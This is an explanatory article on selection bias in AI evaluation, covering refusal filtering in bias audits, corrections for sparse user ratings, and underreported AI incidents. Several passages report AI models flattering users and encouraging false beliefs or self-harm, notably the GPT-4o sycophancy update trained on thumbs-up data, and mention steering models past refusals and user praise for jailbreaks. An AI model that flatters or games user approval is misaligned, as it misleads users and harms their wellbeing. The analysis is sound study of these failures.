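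The test does not establish that speech laws caused the gap. Taiwan had the fifth-highest refusal rate for critical material despite strong free speech protections, so something other than local law must also affect refusals. The Board acknowledges that training data, deliberate restrictions and other causes could all contribute.

### The two-channel audit

*Refusal Is Not Scored* recommends that auditors publish both the refusal rate for each group and the amount of biased content among the prompts that the model answered. The refusal rate would have exposed Llama's behaviour at once. It also shows how many prompts the bias measurement covers.

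Auditors need a third category for replies that open with a disclaimer, such as "As an AI, I don't have feelings", and then answer. In the feelings set, 28 American answers and eight North Korean ones began this way. Counting them as refusals would raise the American total from 20 to 48 and the North Korean total from 43 to 51, reducing the ratio of North Korean to American refusals from 2.15 to 1.06. Almost the whole gap would disappear because the refusal totals would include people who got an answer.

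Even when an audit reports refusals separately, its content scores compare only the prompts the model answered, and these can differ between groups. Suppose a model would give biased answers to 30 of 100 prompts about each of two groups if it answered them all. It answers every prompt about the first group but refuses 40 about the second, including 20 that would have produced biased answers. The measured rates are then 30% for the first group and 17% (10 of 60) for the second. The model appears less biased against the second group because it refused most of the prompts that would have revealed its bias. In the terms used earlier, the content scores for the refused prompts are missing not at random.

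Pooling several models adds another distortion. After filtering, Llama wrote 25% of the American answers in the feelings set but only 12% of the North Korean ones. Suppose 50% of Llama's answers and 10% of the other models' answers were biased, regardless of nationality. The pooled rates would be 20% for Americans and about 15% for North Koreans, even though no model treated the two differently. Calculating the rates for each model separately avoids this.

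The Oversight Board's results on opinions have the same weakness. When models gave an opinion, they were more likely to say people should support permissive governments than restrictive ones. But Llama 4 Maverick and Grok 4 Fast account for most of that difference, partly because they rarely refused and so supplied many of the answers. Overall, models refused 41% of the time for both permissive and restrictive jurisdictions, but the two sets of answers are still not comparable, because Claude Sonnet 4 refused more often for permissive jurisdictions and Gemini 3 Pro for restrictive ones.

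As with benchmark scores, an auditor can reduce the selection problem by using only prompts that the model answered for both groups, but this may leave very little data. Llama answered only two North Korean prompts in the actions set, so at most two matched pairs were possible. An auditor can also make the model answer. *Refusal Is Not Scored* discusses work by Himelstein and colleagues (2026), who steer a model past its refusals and score the result. This supplies the missing text, but it comes from an altered model and may differ from anything a user would see.

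### Filtering when comparing versions of a model

Selection also matters when researchers compare two versions of one model instead of two groups of people. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, trained five models to sound warmer and compared their error rates with those of the originals. They used a phrase list to find refusals and abstentions, and excluded both from most of their tests. These are the numbers that the list caught among 14,000 responses per version to MedQA, the set of medical licensing questions:

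| Model | Original version | Warm version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-70B | 633 | 50 |
| Llama-8B | 708 | 56 |
| GPT-4o | 40 | 35 |
| Mistral-Small | 60 | 91 |
| Qwen-32B | 32 | 64 |

Warmth training cut non-answers to medical questions by 92% in both Llama models and increased them in Mistral-Small and Qwen-32B. The error rates do not reflect these changes. A separate test on harmful requests did not reveal them either, since the warm and original models refused at similar rates.

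The researchers seem to have kept only prompts that both versions answered. The original Llama-70B's accuracy on plain questions is 78.46% in the comparison with the warm version but 78.25% in the comparison with a version trained to sound cold, which would happen if each comparison used its own set of shared prompts. Using only shared prompts makes the comparison fair but leaves out at least 583 medical questions that the warm Llama-70B answered and the original did not. Those answers matter to anyone deciding whether to release the warm version, because they are advice that users would not have received from the original.

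The main finding probably holds despite the excluded responses. On MedQA, these were 2.1% of the total for the original models and 0.4% for the warm ones, while warmth training raised the error rate by 8.6 percentage points. The result could reverse only if refusals were heavily concentrated in the plain questions used to calculate that increase. In a test about conspiracy theories and other disinformation, Ibrahim and colleagues counted refusals as correct instead of dropping them. This suits a test of whether a model promotes falsehoods, since declining to discuss a falsehood does not promote it.

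### When filtering is sound

A refusal such as "I can't assist with that request" makes no claim about the person in the prompt, so a content score for it is mostly noise. *Refusal Is Not Scored* concedes that filtering out refusals is defensible for this reason, and its HurtLex result illustrates what can go wrong without filtering. Counting refusals as unbiased content is no better, because a model could then improve its score by refusing more.

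Filtering out refusals is therefore correct when an audit measures only the content of the answers. For example, a publisher who wants to know how often a chatbot's articles contain stereotypes can ignore refused requests, because they produce no articles. The selection problem arises only when someone uses the result to compare how the model is disposed to treat different groups. A model's answers about two groups can contain similar amounts of bias even if it doesn't treat the groups equally.

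Some unequal refusals may be justified, for instance if a request could breach sanctions, but an auditor has to count the refusals before anyone can ask whether there was a good reason for them. Counting them takes almost no extra work, since the filter has already identified them.

How missing responses are treated may also make little difference when there are few of them. In *GYROval*, the test of cultural values, 1.79% of the 148,500 English responses were unusable, and only 51 of those were explicit refusals. *GYROval* compared 48 analytical specifications, varying the treatment of missing responses, a duplicated question, the averaging method and the minimum number of valid runs. It measured how consistent the ranking of 20 models was across topics and roles, on a scale from 0 to 1. Replacing missing responses with the most common response, instead of dropping them, changed that measure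 by at most 0.0051.

This check filled only 1,518 of the 2,658 unusable responses. The other 1,140 match the 38 cases in which a model gave no usable answer to a scenario in any of its 30 runs (38 × 30), so there was no most common response to copy. Three models each lost 11 of the 225 scenarios this way, enough to move a model's overall score by up to about 5 percentage points. GYROval is good evidence that scattered gaps did not affect its rankings, but weaker evidence about questions that a model never answers.

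## Estimating quality when most users give no feedback

A company that wants to know whether its chatbot satisfies users has little feedback to go on, because few users ever click the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) puts the rate at 0.5% to 5% of interactions for commercial systems. The users who click are also unrepresentative, since people have more reason to complain about a bad answer than to praise a good one.

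### How 80% satisfaction becomes 33% approval

An invented chatbot handles 100,000 chats in a month, and 80% of them satisfy the user.

| Users | Chats | Share who rate | Ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied | 80,000 | 0.5% | 400 thumbs up |
| Dissatisfied | 20,000 | 4% | 800 thumbs down |
| All | 100,000 | 1.2% | 1,200, of which 33% are thumbs up |

The company's dashboard shows 33% approval, and more traffic would not change that.

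Let k be the response ratio, meaning how many times likelier a dissatisfied user is to rate than a satisfied one. Then

odds of a thumbs up among ratings = odds of satisfaction among all chats ÷ k

Here the true odds are 4 to 1 and k is 8, so the odds among ratings are 1 to 2.

The company can still use approval to compare versions of its chatbot if k stays the same, because any rise then means that users are happier. But a new version can change k. If it flatters people, and satisfied users start to rate 1% of their chats instead of 0.5%, the company gets 800 thumbs up and 800 thumbs down. Approval rises to 50% although satisfaction is still 80%. Assigning users to the two versions at random does not prevent this, because the version affects who rates.

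### Corrections that use the rest of the record

The company knows more about each chat than whether the user rated it. In a second invented example, the chance that a user rates a chat depends only on its topic.

| Topic | Chats | Satisfied | Share rated | Thumbs up | Thumbs down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 20,000 | 50% | 5% | 500 | 500 |
| Writing | 80,000 | 87.5% | 1% | 700 | 100 |

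True satisfaction is again 80%, but only 67% of the ratings are thumbs up, because coding makes up 20% of the chats but 56% of the ratings.

**Weighting by topic share** fixes this. Statisticians call it post-stratification:

Q = Σ w_c × p_c

Q is the estimated satisfaction, w_c is a topic's share of all chats, and p_c is the share of that topic's ratings that are thumbs up. The estimate is 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 87.5% = 80%. The method assumes that, within each topic, satisfied and dissatisfied users are equally likely to rate, and it needs some ratings in every topic.

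**Inverse-probability weighting** makes each rating count for all the chats it represents:

Q = (1/n) Σ R × Y / e(X)

As before, R is 1 if a chat has a rating, Y is 1 for a thumbs up and 0 for a thumbs down, and X is the rest of the record. e(X) is the chance that a chat with a given X gets a rating. A thumbs up in coding counts as 1/0.05 = 20 chats and one in writing as 1/0.01 = 100, so the total is 500 × 20 + 700 × 100 = 80,000 satisfied chats out of 100,000.

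With topics alone, the two methods are the same calculation. Inverse-probability weighting is more useful when the analyst also wants to account for length, language and time of day, because a statistical model can estimate e(X) for each chat. That model has to be correct, and the ratings still have to be missing at random. Very small probabilities also make the result unstable. If a chat had a 0.1% chance of being rated, its rating would count as 1,000 chats and move the estimate by a percentage point.

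An analyst can instead fit a model m(X) that predicts satisfaction from the rated chats, apply it to every chat, and average the predictions. This needs the prediction model to be right. **The doubly robust estimator** combines both approaches:

Q = (1/n) Σ [ m(X) + R × (Y − m(X)) / e(X) ]

This method starts with the predictions and then uses the rated chats to correct them. Suppose a crude model predicts 70% satisfaction for every chat, or 70,000 satisfied chats in total. In coding, 500 ratings exceed the prediction by 0.3 and 500 fall short by 0.7, for a net error of −200. With a weight of 20, the correction is −4,000 chats. In writing, the net error is +140 and the weight is 100, so the correction is +14,000. The corrected total is 80,000, which is right. If the predictions are right but the rating probabilities are wrong, the errors within each topic cancel out, so the wrong weights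 don't affect the total.

Zeng and colleagues checked this in a simulation with 10,000 observations. They made a model wrong by fitting a straight line to a curved relationship. The table shows mean squared error, so lower is better.

| Which model is right | Prediction alone | Inverse-probability weighting | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Only the prediction model | 0.06 | 2.70 | 0.06 |
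| Only the rating-probability model | 2.04 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Neither | 2.06 | 2.69 | 2.58 |

The doubly robust estimator requires only one of its two models to be correct. If both are wrong, it offers no protection against bias, and here it did worse than prediction alone.

### Many chats from one user

A user who opens 20 chats about the same broken spreadsheet may leave 20 thumbs down, which is closer to one opinion than to 20. If the 1,200 ratings in the opening example came from 1,200 unrelated people, the standard error of the 33% would be 1.4 percentage points. If they came from 60 people who each gave 20 identical ratings, it would be 6.1 points. Treating repeated ratings from the same user as independent makes the company too confident in its estimate.

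Zeng and colleagues deal with this by treating each user as a cluster. They add up each cluster's contributions to the doubly robust formula and measure how much the totals vary between clusters. Their method can also account for a user's history. Someone who has had three useless answers in a row may stop rating, so a model of who rates should include a summary of earlier chats as well as the current chat. In their simulations, adding the right summary reduced the error.

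Zeng and colleagues then tested the method on OpenAssistant Conversations, a public dataset in which people had scored messages for quality, creativity, humour and toxicity. After cleaning, it held 81,937 messages in 9,808 branching conversations. They hid some of the scores and tried to recover the true averages. Simple averages of the remaining scores were biased, and their confidence intervals did not contain the true values. The doubly robust estimates were closer, though for humour the confidence interval contained the true average only when it allowed for clusters. When conversation history influenced which scores were hidden, allowing for clusters widened the intervals by at least 10%.

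This is good evidence that the estimator works when its assumption holds, but it does not show that the assumption holds for real users. Zeng and colleagues used a formula based on the messages' content to choose which scores to hide, so the scores were missing at random by design. The clusters were also conversations rather than users.

### When dissatisfaction itself prompts the rating

None of these corrections would fix the estimate in the opening example. If dissatisfied users are eight times as likely as satisfied users to leave a rating within every topic, the ratings are missing not at random. Measured approval is then too low in every topic, and reweighting the topics cannot correct it.

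Let q be true satisfaction, and let r₊ and r₋ be the chances that a satisfied and a dissatisfied user leave a rating. The company can observe two numbers:

thumbs up per chat = q × r₊ = 0.4%

thumbs down per chat = (1 − q) × r₋ = 0.8%

Two equations cannot determine three unknowns. Every row below would produce exactly 400 thumbs up and 800 thumbs down.

| True satisfaction | Satisfied users who rate | Dissatisfied users who rate | Response ratio |
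|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 1.2% | 1.2% | 1 |
| 50% | 0.8% | 1.6% | 2 |
| 80% | 0.5% | 4% | 8 |
| 95% | 0.42% | 16% | 38 |

Morandi and Viswanathan, at Cisco, measured how much this matters using UltraFeedback, a public collection of model responses scored from 1 to 10 by GPT-4. They counted a score of 7 or more as satisfying, which made the true satisfaction rate 62.5%. They simulated users who rated only some responses, with a response ratio that varied by topic between 1 and a chosen maximum. The table shows the error of three estimates in percentage points.

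| Maximum response ratio | Raw approval | Topic weighting | Model with prior knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 0.2 | 12.5 |
| 3 | 18.0 | 11.8 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 36.3 | 24.6 | 7.7 |
| 30 | 43.0 | 31.2 | 12.9 |

The paper's abstract gives the error of raw approval as 25 to 43 points over this range, but its results start at 2.5, so the 25 is probably a misprint. The model in the last column was off by 4 to 13 points. Morandi and Viswanathan also tried four statistical models without the prior knowledge, and these were off by 22 to 33 points when the maximum ratio was 10.

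The model's prior assumed that about 7% of satisfied users would rate and that dissatisfied users would be about 2.5 times as likely to do so, with wide margins around both figures. It assumed little about satisfaction itself. At a maximum ratio of 10, the model's 95% interval for the share of satisfied users ran from 38% to 72%, and intervals of this kind contained the true value in all 50 repeats of the simulation. A model based on topics alone gave intervals only about 6 points wide, which missed the true value all 50 times. The wide interval reflects the uncertainty much better, but a company could not tell from it whether most of its users were satisfied.

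The result also depends on how well the model's prior expectations match users' actual behavior. Simulated satisfied users rated between 2% and 12% of the time, depending on topic, and the average matched the model's expected rate of 7%. When dissatisfied users were no more likely to rate than anyone else, the model with prior knowledge was the least accurate of the seven methods, because it corrected for a bias that did not exist.

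Morandi and Viswanathan suggest that a company estimate its expectations from its dashboard, by doubling the rate of thumbs up to get r₊ and dividing thumbs down by thumbs up to get the response ratio. In the opening example, this gives 0.8% and 2, the row of the table with 50% satisfaction. Any other pair of counts would also give 50%, because the procedure assumes that half of users are satisfied. They argue that the procedure is not circular because their margins are wide enough for any average satisfaction between 30% and 70%. Wide margins help the interval reflect the uncertainty, but its centre stays near the assumed value. The method is easier to defend for tracking changes, provided that the company fixes the expectations once and users' rating habits stay the same.

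Morandi and Viswanathan also cite a commercial deployment with 34% approval and a "recovered true quality" of 83%. The figures come from Morandi's own 2025 disclosure with Gupta. The word "recovered" suggests that the 83% is an estimate rather than an independent measurement. The disclosure's core method was also among those that did badly in the later simulation, missing the true value by 26 points. A gap this large between approval and quality is possible, since it would take a response ratio of about 9.5, but the 83% figure is weak evidence that it occurred.

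A small random sample of chats avoids the self-selection bias that can distort even a large set of volunteered ratings. If reviewers judged 500 randomly chosen chats and found 80% satisfactory, the standard error would be 1.8 percentage points. Morandi and Viswanathan recommend using such a set of human labels to check their model. However, reviewers' judgments can differ from users', and a survey of users would also have non-response.

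### Leaving, regenerating and rephrasing

When users don't rate a chat, companies can still record what they do next, but these actions are ambiguous. Someone who leaves after one answer may have got the recipe they wanted or may have given up. Someone who regenerates an answer may have found the first one wrong or want three slogans to choose from. A rephrased question often means the answer missed the point, but it can also mean the answer helped the user see what to ask.

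*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) looked for implicit feedback in users' follow-up messages. The study used two public collections of chats: LMSYS, from a website where people compare models, and WildChat, from a free chatbot whose users agreed to share their logs. In about 100 conversations, the researchers labelled every user message after the first as praise, one of four kinds of negative feedback (rephrasing, pointing out an error, correcting it, or asking for something missing), or no feedback. Later in a conversation, more than half of the messages contained feedback. Most of it was negative and praise was rare. Follow-up messages therefore provide far more data than thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, but are similarly skewed towards complaints.

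Finding this feedback automatically is hard. Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, which found 36% of the messages with feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none. The negative feedback category is also broad enough to include "Could you label the y-axis?", although the user may have been happy with the chart and wanted to improve it.

Saito, Numaya and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fluent Responses*, had a better standard of comparison because the users themselves had marked which ChatGPT responses dissatisfied them. Of 824 user messages in 107 conversations, 17.8% followed such a response. The researchers tested whether a program could identify these messages. They scored each method by its precision (the share of flagged messages that followed a dissatisfying response), averaged over stricter and looser settings. Random flagging would score about 17.8%, while the best methods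 scored about 33% and GPT-5.1 scored 26%.

The user's reply contributed little even to that modest success. The best model scored 33.1% from the user's next message and 32.0% from the chatbot's response alone, a difference well within the variation between test runs. Some methods improved when they could compare the message with the user's previous one. The dissatisfied messages this helped to find were short, averaging about ten words. One user, who had asked for an Instagram bio, wrote only "SHORTER". The data set is small and newer models may do better, though no model can detect dissatisfaction that users don't express.

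Treating an implicit signal as a rating also gives the wrong estimate of overall satisfaction. Suppose 30% of dissatisfied users and 10% of satisfied users rephrase their question. If 80% of users are satisfied, 14% of all users rephrase, and more than half of those who do are satisfied. A company that counted each rephrased question as a thumbs down would report 86% satisfaction. To recover the true 80%, it would need to know the rephrasing rate in each group, which requires a sample of chats in which satisfaction is known.

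Implicit signals are also incomplete. The last answer in every conversation has no follow-up message, so any study of follow-ups misses users who left dissatisfied after it. Robinson and colleagues describe a similar gap in video recommendations, where a service can measure watch time only for videos that people click on. These signals are therefore better for choosing which chats a reviewer should read than for calculating a satisfaction rate.

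### Users who opt out of data use

Some users don't let a company analyse their chats or use them for training. Depending on the company's rules, these chats may be missing from the feedback file entirely, rather than included with an empty rating. Weighting can't correct for chats left out this way, because the analyst doesn't know their topic or length and they had no chance of appearing in the data.

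Opting out is unlikely to be random. People who discuss a lawsuit, an illness or an employer's secrets have more reason to opt out, and a bad answer may also harm them more. WildChat has a stronger form of the same limitation, since everyone in it agreed to share their logs in exchange for free access.

If the company knows how many chats are missing, it can calculate how much they could change the result. With another 25,000 chats from users who opted out, overall satisfaction in the opening example would be between 64% (if none of those chats satisfied the user) and 84% (if all of them did), even if the company knew the 80% exactly. The company can avoid this problem by reporting the result as "80% of chats from users who allow analysis", which correctly states which chats the figure covers.

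### The rating penalty for refusals

Even if every user rated the answers, the ratings would measure only whether users liked them. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer" (2026)* reports an experiment comparing users' satisfaction with chatbots' genuine responses, hallucinations (made-up answers) and refusals. In every version of the experiment that included refusals, participants were most satisfied with genuine responses, less satisfied with hallucinations and least satisfied with refusals.

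When refusals were infrequent, explaining them raised participants' satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91 on the study's scale. Average satisfaction over all responses was still slightly below that of participants who met no refusals. Meeting refusals had no significant effect on how participants judged the other responses.

Low ratings for "unable to answer" responses are a problem whether the response is a refusal or an abstention. A company that chooses between two versions of a model by their ratings will tend to prefer the one that invents an answer over the one that abstains. Benchmarks that give no credit for "I don't know" have the same effect.

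Evidence from real conversations suggests that refusals account for little of the overall dissatisfaction. In Liu and colleagues' samples, about 2.5% of LMSYS responses and under 1% of WildChat responses were refusals, and the share was about the same whether the user's next message was positive, negative or chosen at random. This is consistent with the experiment, because refusals can be very annoying and still be too rare to cause many of the complaints. The samples can't include users who left after a refusal without sending another message. With about 25 refusals per 1,000 LMSYS responses, only a large difference between the groups would have been detectable.

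Liu and colleagues found that prompts that led to positive feedback were slightly more toxic than average, and that users tended to praise the model for not refusing inappropriate requests. In LMSYS, many of these prompts were attempts to get past the model's safeguards, and the praise served as encouragement. Training a model to repeat whatever earned praise would therefore reward some of its safety failures.

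### Harms that users do not notice or welcome

Users give a thumbs down only if they notice that something is wrong. Suppose 100 of the 100,000 chats contain dangerously bad advice, and ten of those users notice while the other 90 are pleased. At the rating rates from the opening example, the company can expect 0.4 thumbs down from the ten and 0.45 thumbs up from the 90. These chats would get slightly more praise than complaints, and any complaint would be mixed in with about 800 others. Correcting for non-response would not fix this, because the 90 users really were satisfied.

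In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for disempowerment potential, meaning that a conversation could lead users to false beliefs, to value judgments that aren't their own, or to actions that conflict with their values. The most common severe kind, a serious risk of distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. In separate data from users who had submitted feedback, conversations with moderate or severe potential received thumbs up at a higher rate than the baseline.

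The researchers also found about 50 cases in which users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, such as conspiracy theories, with the chatbot's encouragement and acted on them. Most of these users expressed continued belief rather than regret. In about 50 other cases, users sent messages the chatbot had drafted and often regretted it immediately. Bad ratings might reveal some of the regretted messages but are unlikely to reveal a delusion the user still believes. Sharma and colleagues found no confirmed cases of distorted value judgments, but warn that this does not mean none exist, because their method depends on users recognising the harm within the same conversation.

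Selection limits what the feedback data can show about change over time. The share of conversations with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers can't tell whether the conversations changed or a different mix of people began sending feedback.

The best-known case of ratings misleading a developer is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Among several changes, OpenAI had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a reward signal in training, so the model learned to produce responses like those users had rated well.

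Before the launch, OpenAI had tried the model on a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares two versions on different groups of people. These users seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's launch process had no test for sycophancy, and the company went ahead because of the users' response. It finished the rollout on April 25 and began to reverse it three days later.

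OpenAI's early assessment is that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift because it can favour agreeable responses. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It did not publish a test of the thumbs data alone, so how much they contributed is unknown.

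It is also unclear how much non-response contributed. Flattered users may have been more likely to give feedback, which would have inflated approval as in the invented example. But agreeable answers might still have been rated higher if everyone had rated every chat, because many people like to hear that they are right. In that case, a better estimate of satisfaction would have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong decision.

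Training on ratings can also make the next round of ratings less informative. If people who dislike flattery stopped using a flattering chatbot, the remaining users would rate it more highly, and training on their ratings would make the next version even more flattering.

After the reversal, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when A/B tests look good. It also planned an early testing phase for users who volunteer to give feedback. Volunteers will probably comment more than ordinary users do, but they are also self-selected. The sycophancy tests address the problem more directly, because the tester chooses the prompts and scores every response, whether or not a user would have complained.

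## Unreported incidents and questions companies decline to answer

Nobody can count unreported AI incidents the way a company that collects ratings can count unrated chats, because most of the incidents leave no record in any database. The number of recorded incidents therefore depends on how many people noticed and reported a problem as well as on how many problems there were.

### How incidents drop out of the record

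*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes six stages an incident must pass before it appears in a public database. The credit model below is based on one of the paper's examples, and the other cases are invented.

| Stage | What has to happen | How an incident can drop out |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Someone notices the harm | A credit model penalises certain postcodes, and no applicant sees the pattern |
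| Attribution | Someone recognises it as an AI failure | A hospital blames a wrong dose on a nurse instead of its software |
| Recording | Someone makes a record, and the record survives | A company deletes the chat log after 30 days |
| Disclosure | The record reaches someone who reports it | A legal settlement forbids the victim to talk |
| Capture | The database picks up the report | The only article is in Thai, and no contributor reads Thai |
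| Scope | The report fits the database's definition | The database covers only injuries, and the victim lost money |

Suppose a chatbot harms 10,000 people in a year. Each percentage below is the share of incidents that pass a stage after reaching it.

| Stage | Share that passes | Incidents left |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 50% | 5,000 |
| Attribution | 40% | 2,000 |
| Recording | 50% | 1,000 |
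| Disclosure | 20% | 200 |
| Capture | 50% | 100 |
| Scope | 80% | 80 |

The database ends up with 80 of the 10,000 incidents, or 0.8%, although no stage removes more than 80% of those that reach it.

Differences between kinds of harm also multiply across the stages. If one kind is twice as likely as another to pass each of the six stages, it is 64 times as likely to appear in the database. Mengesha and colleagues expect databases to over-represent sudden, dramatic harm to English-speaking victims who can make themselves heard, such as a fatal crash that a regulator investigates. Slow harm spread over many people, like the effect of the credit model, will rarely appear.

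A case from a New Jersey high school shows how easily an incident can go unrecorded. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, recount that students allegedly circulated AI-generated nude images of their classmates over the summer, and that the school learned of it in October 2023. Some students and staff reported seeing the images in private chats, but the police did not recover any. The incident became one of the best documented in the database that lists it because parents organised, the press took an interest and lawmakers responded. A similar case at a school with less determined parents might not have been recorded at all.

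### Why counts can rise while the risk per use falls

In the second year of the invented example, people use the chatbot three times as much, but each chat is half as likely to cause harm. Journalists also take an interest in the subject, so the share of incidents that pass the disclosure stage rises from 20% to 40%.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chats | 100 million | 300 million |
| People harmed per million chats | 100 | 50 |
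| People harmed | 10,000 | 15,000 |
| Share of incidents that reach the database | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| Database entries | 80 | 240 |

A headline that recorded incidents had tripled would be correct, even though the number of people harmed rose by only half and each chat became safer. Readers could just as easily make the opposite mistake. If journalists lost interest in the third year and only 0.4% of incidents reached the database, the same 15,000 cases would produce 60 entries, and the chatbot would seem safer than ever.

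Incident counts also depend on how a database collects and groups reports. The AI Incident Database takes submissions from the public, which human editors review. When Mengesha and colleagues wrote, it held 1,460 incidents, and 123 named contributors had supplied 84% of all submissions. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which uses language models to sort news articles and held 9,218 incidents. It processes articles in four-day windows, so a crash in March and a court ruling about it in June can become two incidents. Some of the sixfold difference between the databases therefore comes from their methods.

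A few people's interests can affect the totals even within one database. Richards and colleagues found seven incidents involving ShotSpotter, a system that police use to locate gunfire, and noted that a small team of editors had submitted many of the reports. They warn that incident data usually reflect reporting behaviour more than how often incidents occur.

### Separating harm from exposure

One of the errors that Mengesha and colleagues want to prevent is treating sparse or missing data as an absence of harm. Their framework starts with a precise question about who is at risk, what exposes them, which harmful event to count and over what period. The analyst then estimates harm and exposure separately for two periods. Exposure means the opportunity for harm to occur, such as the number of relevant chats. Dividing harm by exposure gives a rate, and the direction of the two trends determines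 the result:

| | Harm per exposure rising | Harm per exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure rising | Escalating | Mitigating |
| Exposure falling | Concentrating | Receding |

The estimates can come from an authoritative source, such as mandatory crash reports, or from a combination of partial sources. If neither exists, the analyst asks experts for a plausible range. If the experts can't agree, or the range spans more than a factor of 100, the analyst should abstain and call the question "unclassifiable". The analyst can also do this when estimates exist but are too uncertain to establish a trend.

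"Unclassifiable" is a separate category that applies to conclusions rather than data. It keeps people from reading an empty database as reassuring, and it helps a regulator see which data to collect. Mengesha and colleagues applied it to AI-assisted cyberattacks and deepfake scams (fraud that uses faked images, video or voices). Attackers don't announce their attempts and most failures go unreported, so these counts lack a denominator, as bug bounty reports do.

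The framework compares two periods partly because a constant reporting bias cancels out in the ratio between them. If a database captures 1% of incidents in both years, the ratio is still right. In the invented example, though, the share of incidents captured doubled from 0.8% to 1.6%, so the ratio of entries would overstate the growth in harm by a factor of two. In real data, a wave of lawsuits could cause such a change by giving journalists a reason to look for similar cases.

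### Two self-harm entries in 2024 and 12 in 2025

Mengesha and colleagues' main case is conversations in which US users seek support from a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They count an event as harmful if the chatbot encourages these thoughts or fails to discourage them. They used a language model to search the AI Incident Database for matching entries and estimate how many instances of harm each one described.

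| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching entries | 2 | 12 |
| Harm count assigned to those entries | 2 | 10,014 to 110,025 |
| Estimated conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Estimated conversations in which users sought support | 4 million | 12 million |
| Share with a harmful response (arithmetic) | 60% | 33% |

From 2024 to 2025, the number of entries rose sixfold, while the harm count rose at least 5,000-fold. Both 2024 entries described individual suicides. In 2025, six entries described individual cases, three reported safety tests and three were composite narratives, meaning reports about a general pattern. Two composite narratives account for almost all the harm count. One assessed chatbot personas on several platforms, and the other was based on an OpenAI statement about how many users showed signs of suicidal thoughts.

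The OpenAI statement is a poor basis for counting harm. A user who shows signs of suicidal thoughts may get a good response, so the number of such users is closer to a measure of exposure than of harm. Counting them as harmed confuses the two, which the framework is meant to separate. It also undermines the claim that incident databases provide a hard lower bound on harm.

The OECD's monitor returned eight matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After removing duplicates and composite narratives, Mengesha and colleagues had one case for 2024 and three for 2025. An analyst could report a threefold, sixfold or 5,000-fold increase, depending on the database and on what counts as one incident.

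Mengesha and colleagues relied on figures that OpenAI published in October 2025 for their estimates in millions. About 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. They applied this percentage to the estimated number of US users of all chatbots, which grew from 34 million a week in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025. They then used OpenAI's ratings of its own models to estimate that 60% of responses were undesirable until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

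On these estimates, harm grew about 1.7 times and exposure 3 times, so harm per conversation fell by almost half. The trend is therefore classified as "mitigating", even though 2025 had 1.6 million more harmful conversations than 2024. When Mengesha and colleagues allowed for errors of up to a factor of 2 in harm and 1.5 in exposure, their simulation gave "mitigating" a weight of 58.6%, "unclassifiable" 31.6% and "escalating" 9.8%.

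The evidence for the improvement is weaker than the weights suggest. The assumed share of bad responses was constant for the first 19 months, so the whole fall comes from the last five months of 2025 and a company's assessment of its own products. Google had published no comparable figure for Gemini, the second most popular chatbot, so the estimates apply ChatGPT's figures to it, which assumes that the two are alike. OpenAI's ratings also covered "challenging" conversations, in which models probably do worse than usual, so the estimates of 2.4 million and 4 million may be too high.

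These are still better evidence than the rise from two entries to 12. Database entries depend heavily on whether a death led to a news story or a lawsuit, and most conversations of this kind lead to neither. Mengesha and colleagues conclude that harms this private require surveys and data from the companies, because incident reports will not capture them.

### Unknown causes, developers and outcomes

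Incidents that do reach a database often lack important details. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes facts that are unavailable from facts that are unattainable. If a newspaper doesn't know which model a bank used, that fact is unavailable to the database, but the bank could supply it. If the bank kept no logs of what the model did, that fact is unattainable because nobody can recover it. Some questions about cause may also be unanswerable, since they depend on what would have happened without the AI system. Paeth and colleagues conclude that mandatory reporting would reduce but not eliminate these gaps.

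Two taxonomies (sets of labels that researchers add to the entries) explicitly deal with this uncertainty, though the database's editing rules do not. The Goals, Methods, and Failures taxonomy describes what a system was for, how it worked and why it failed. Annotators mark each label as "known" or "potential" and record the passage from the report and their reasoning. If a court later publishes technical evidence, editors can change "potential" to "known" without starting again.

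The other taxonomy comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University. It separates harm that happened from harm that may happen, and tangible harm, such as an injury, from intangible harm, such as a violation of rights. Intangible harm is hard to code because annotators often can't tell whether it definitely occurred or only could have.

At the time, the database had more than 750 incidents, but only 214 had labels from the Georgetown taxonomy and 188 had labels from the other taxonomy. A search for incidents labelled as tangible harm would therefore miss most of the database. Nobody has applied the taxonomy to the unlabelled incidents, so a missing label doesn't mean that an incident was judged harmless.

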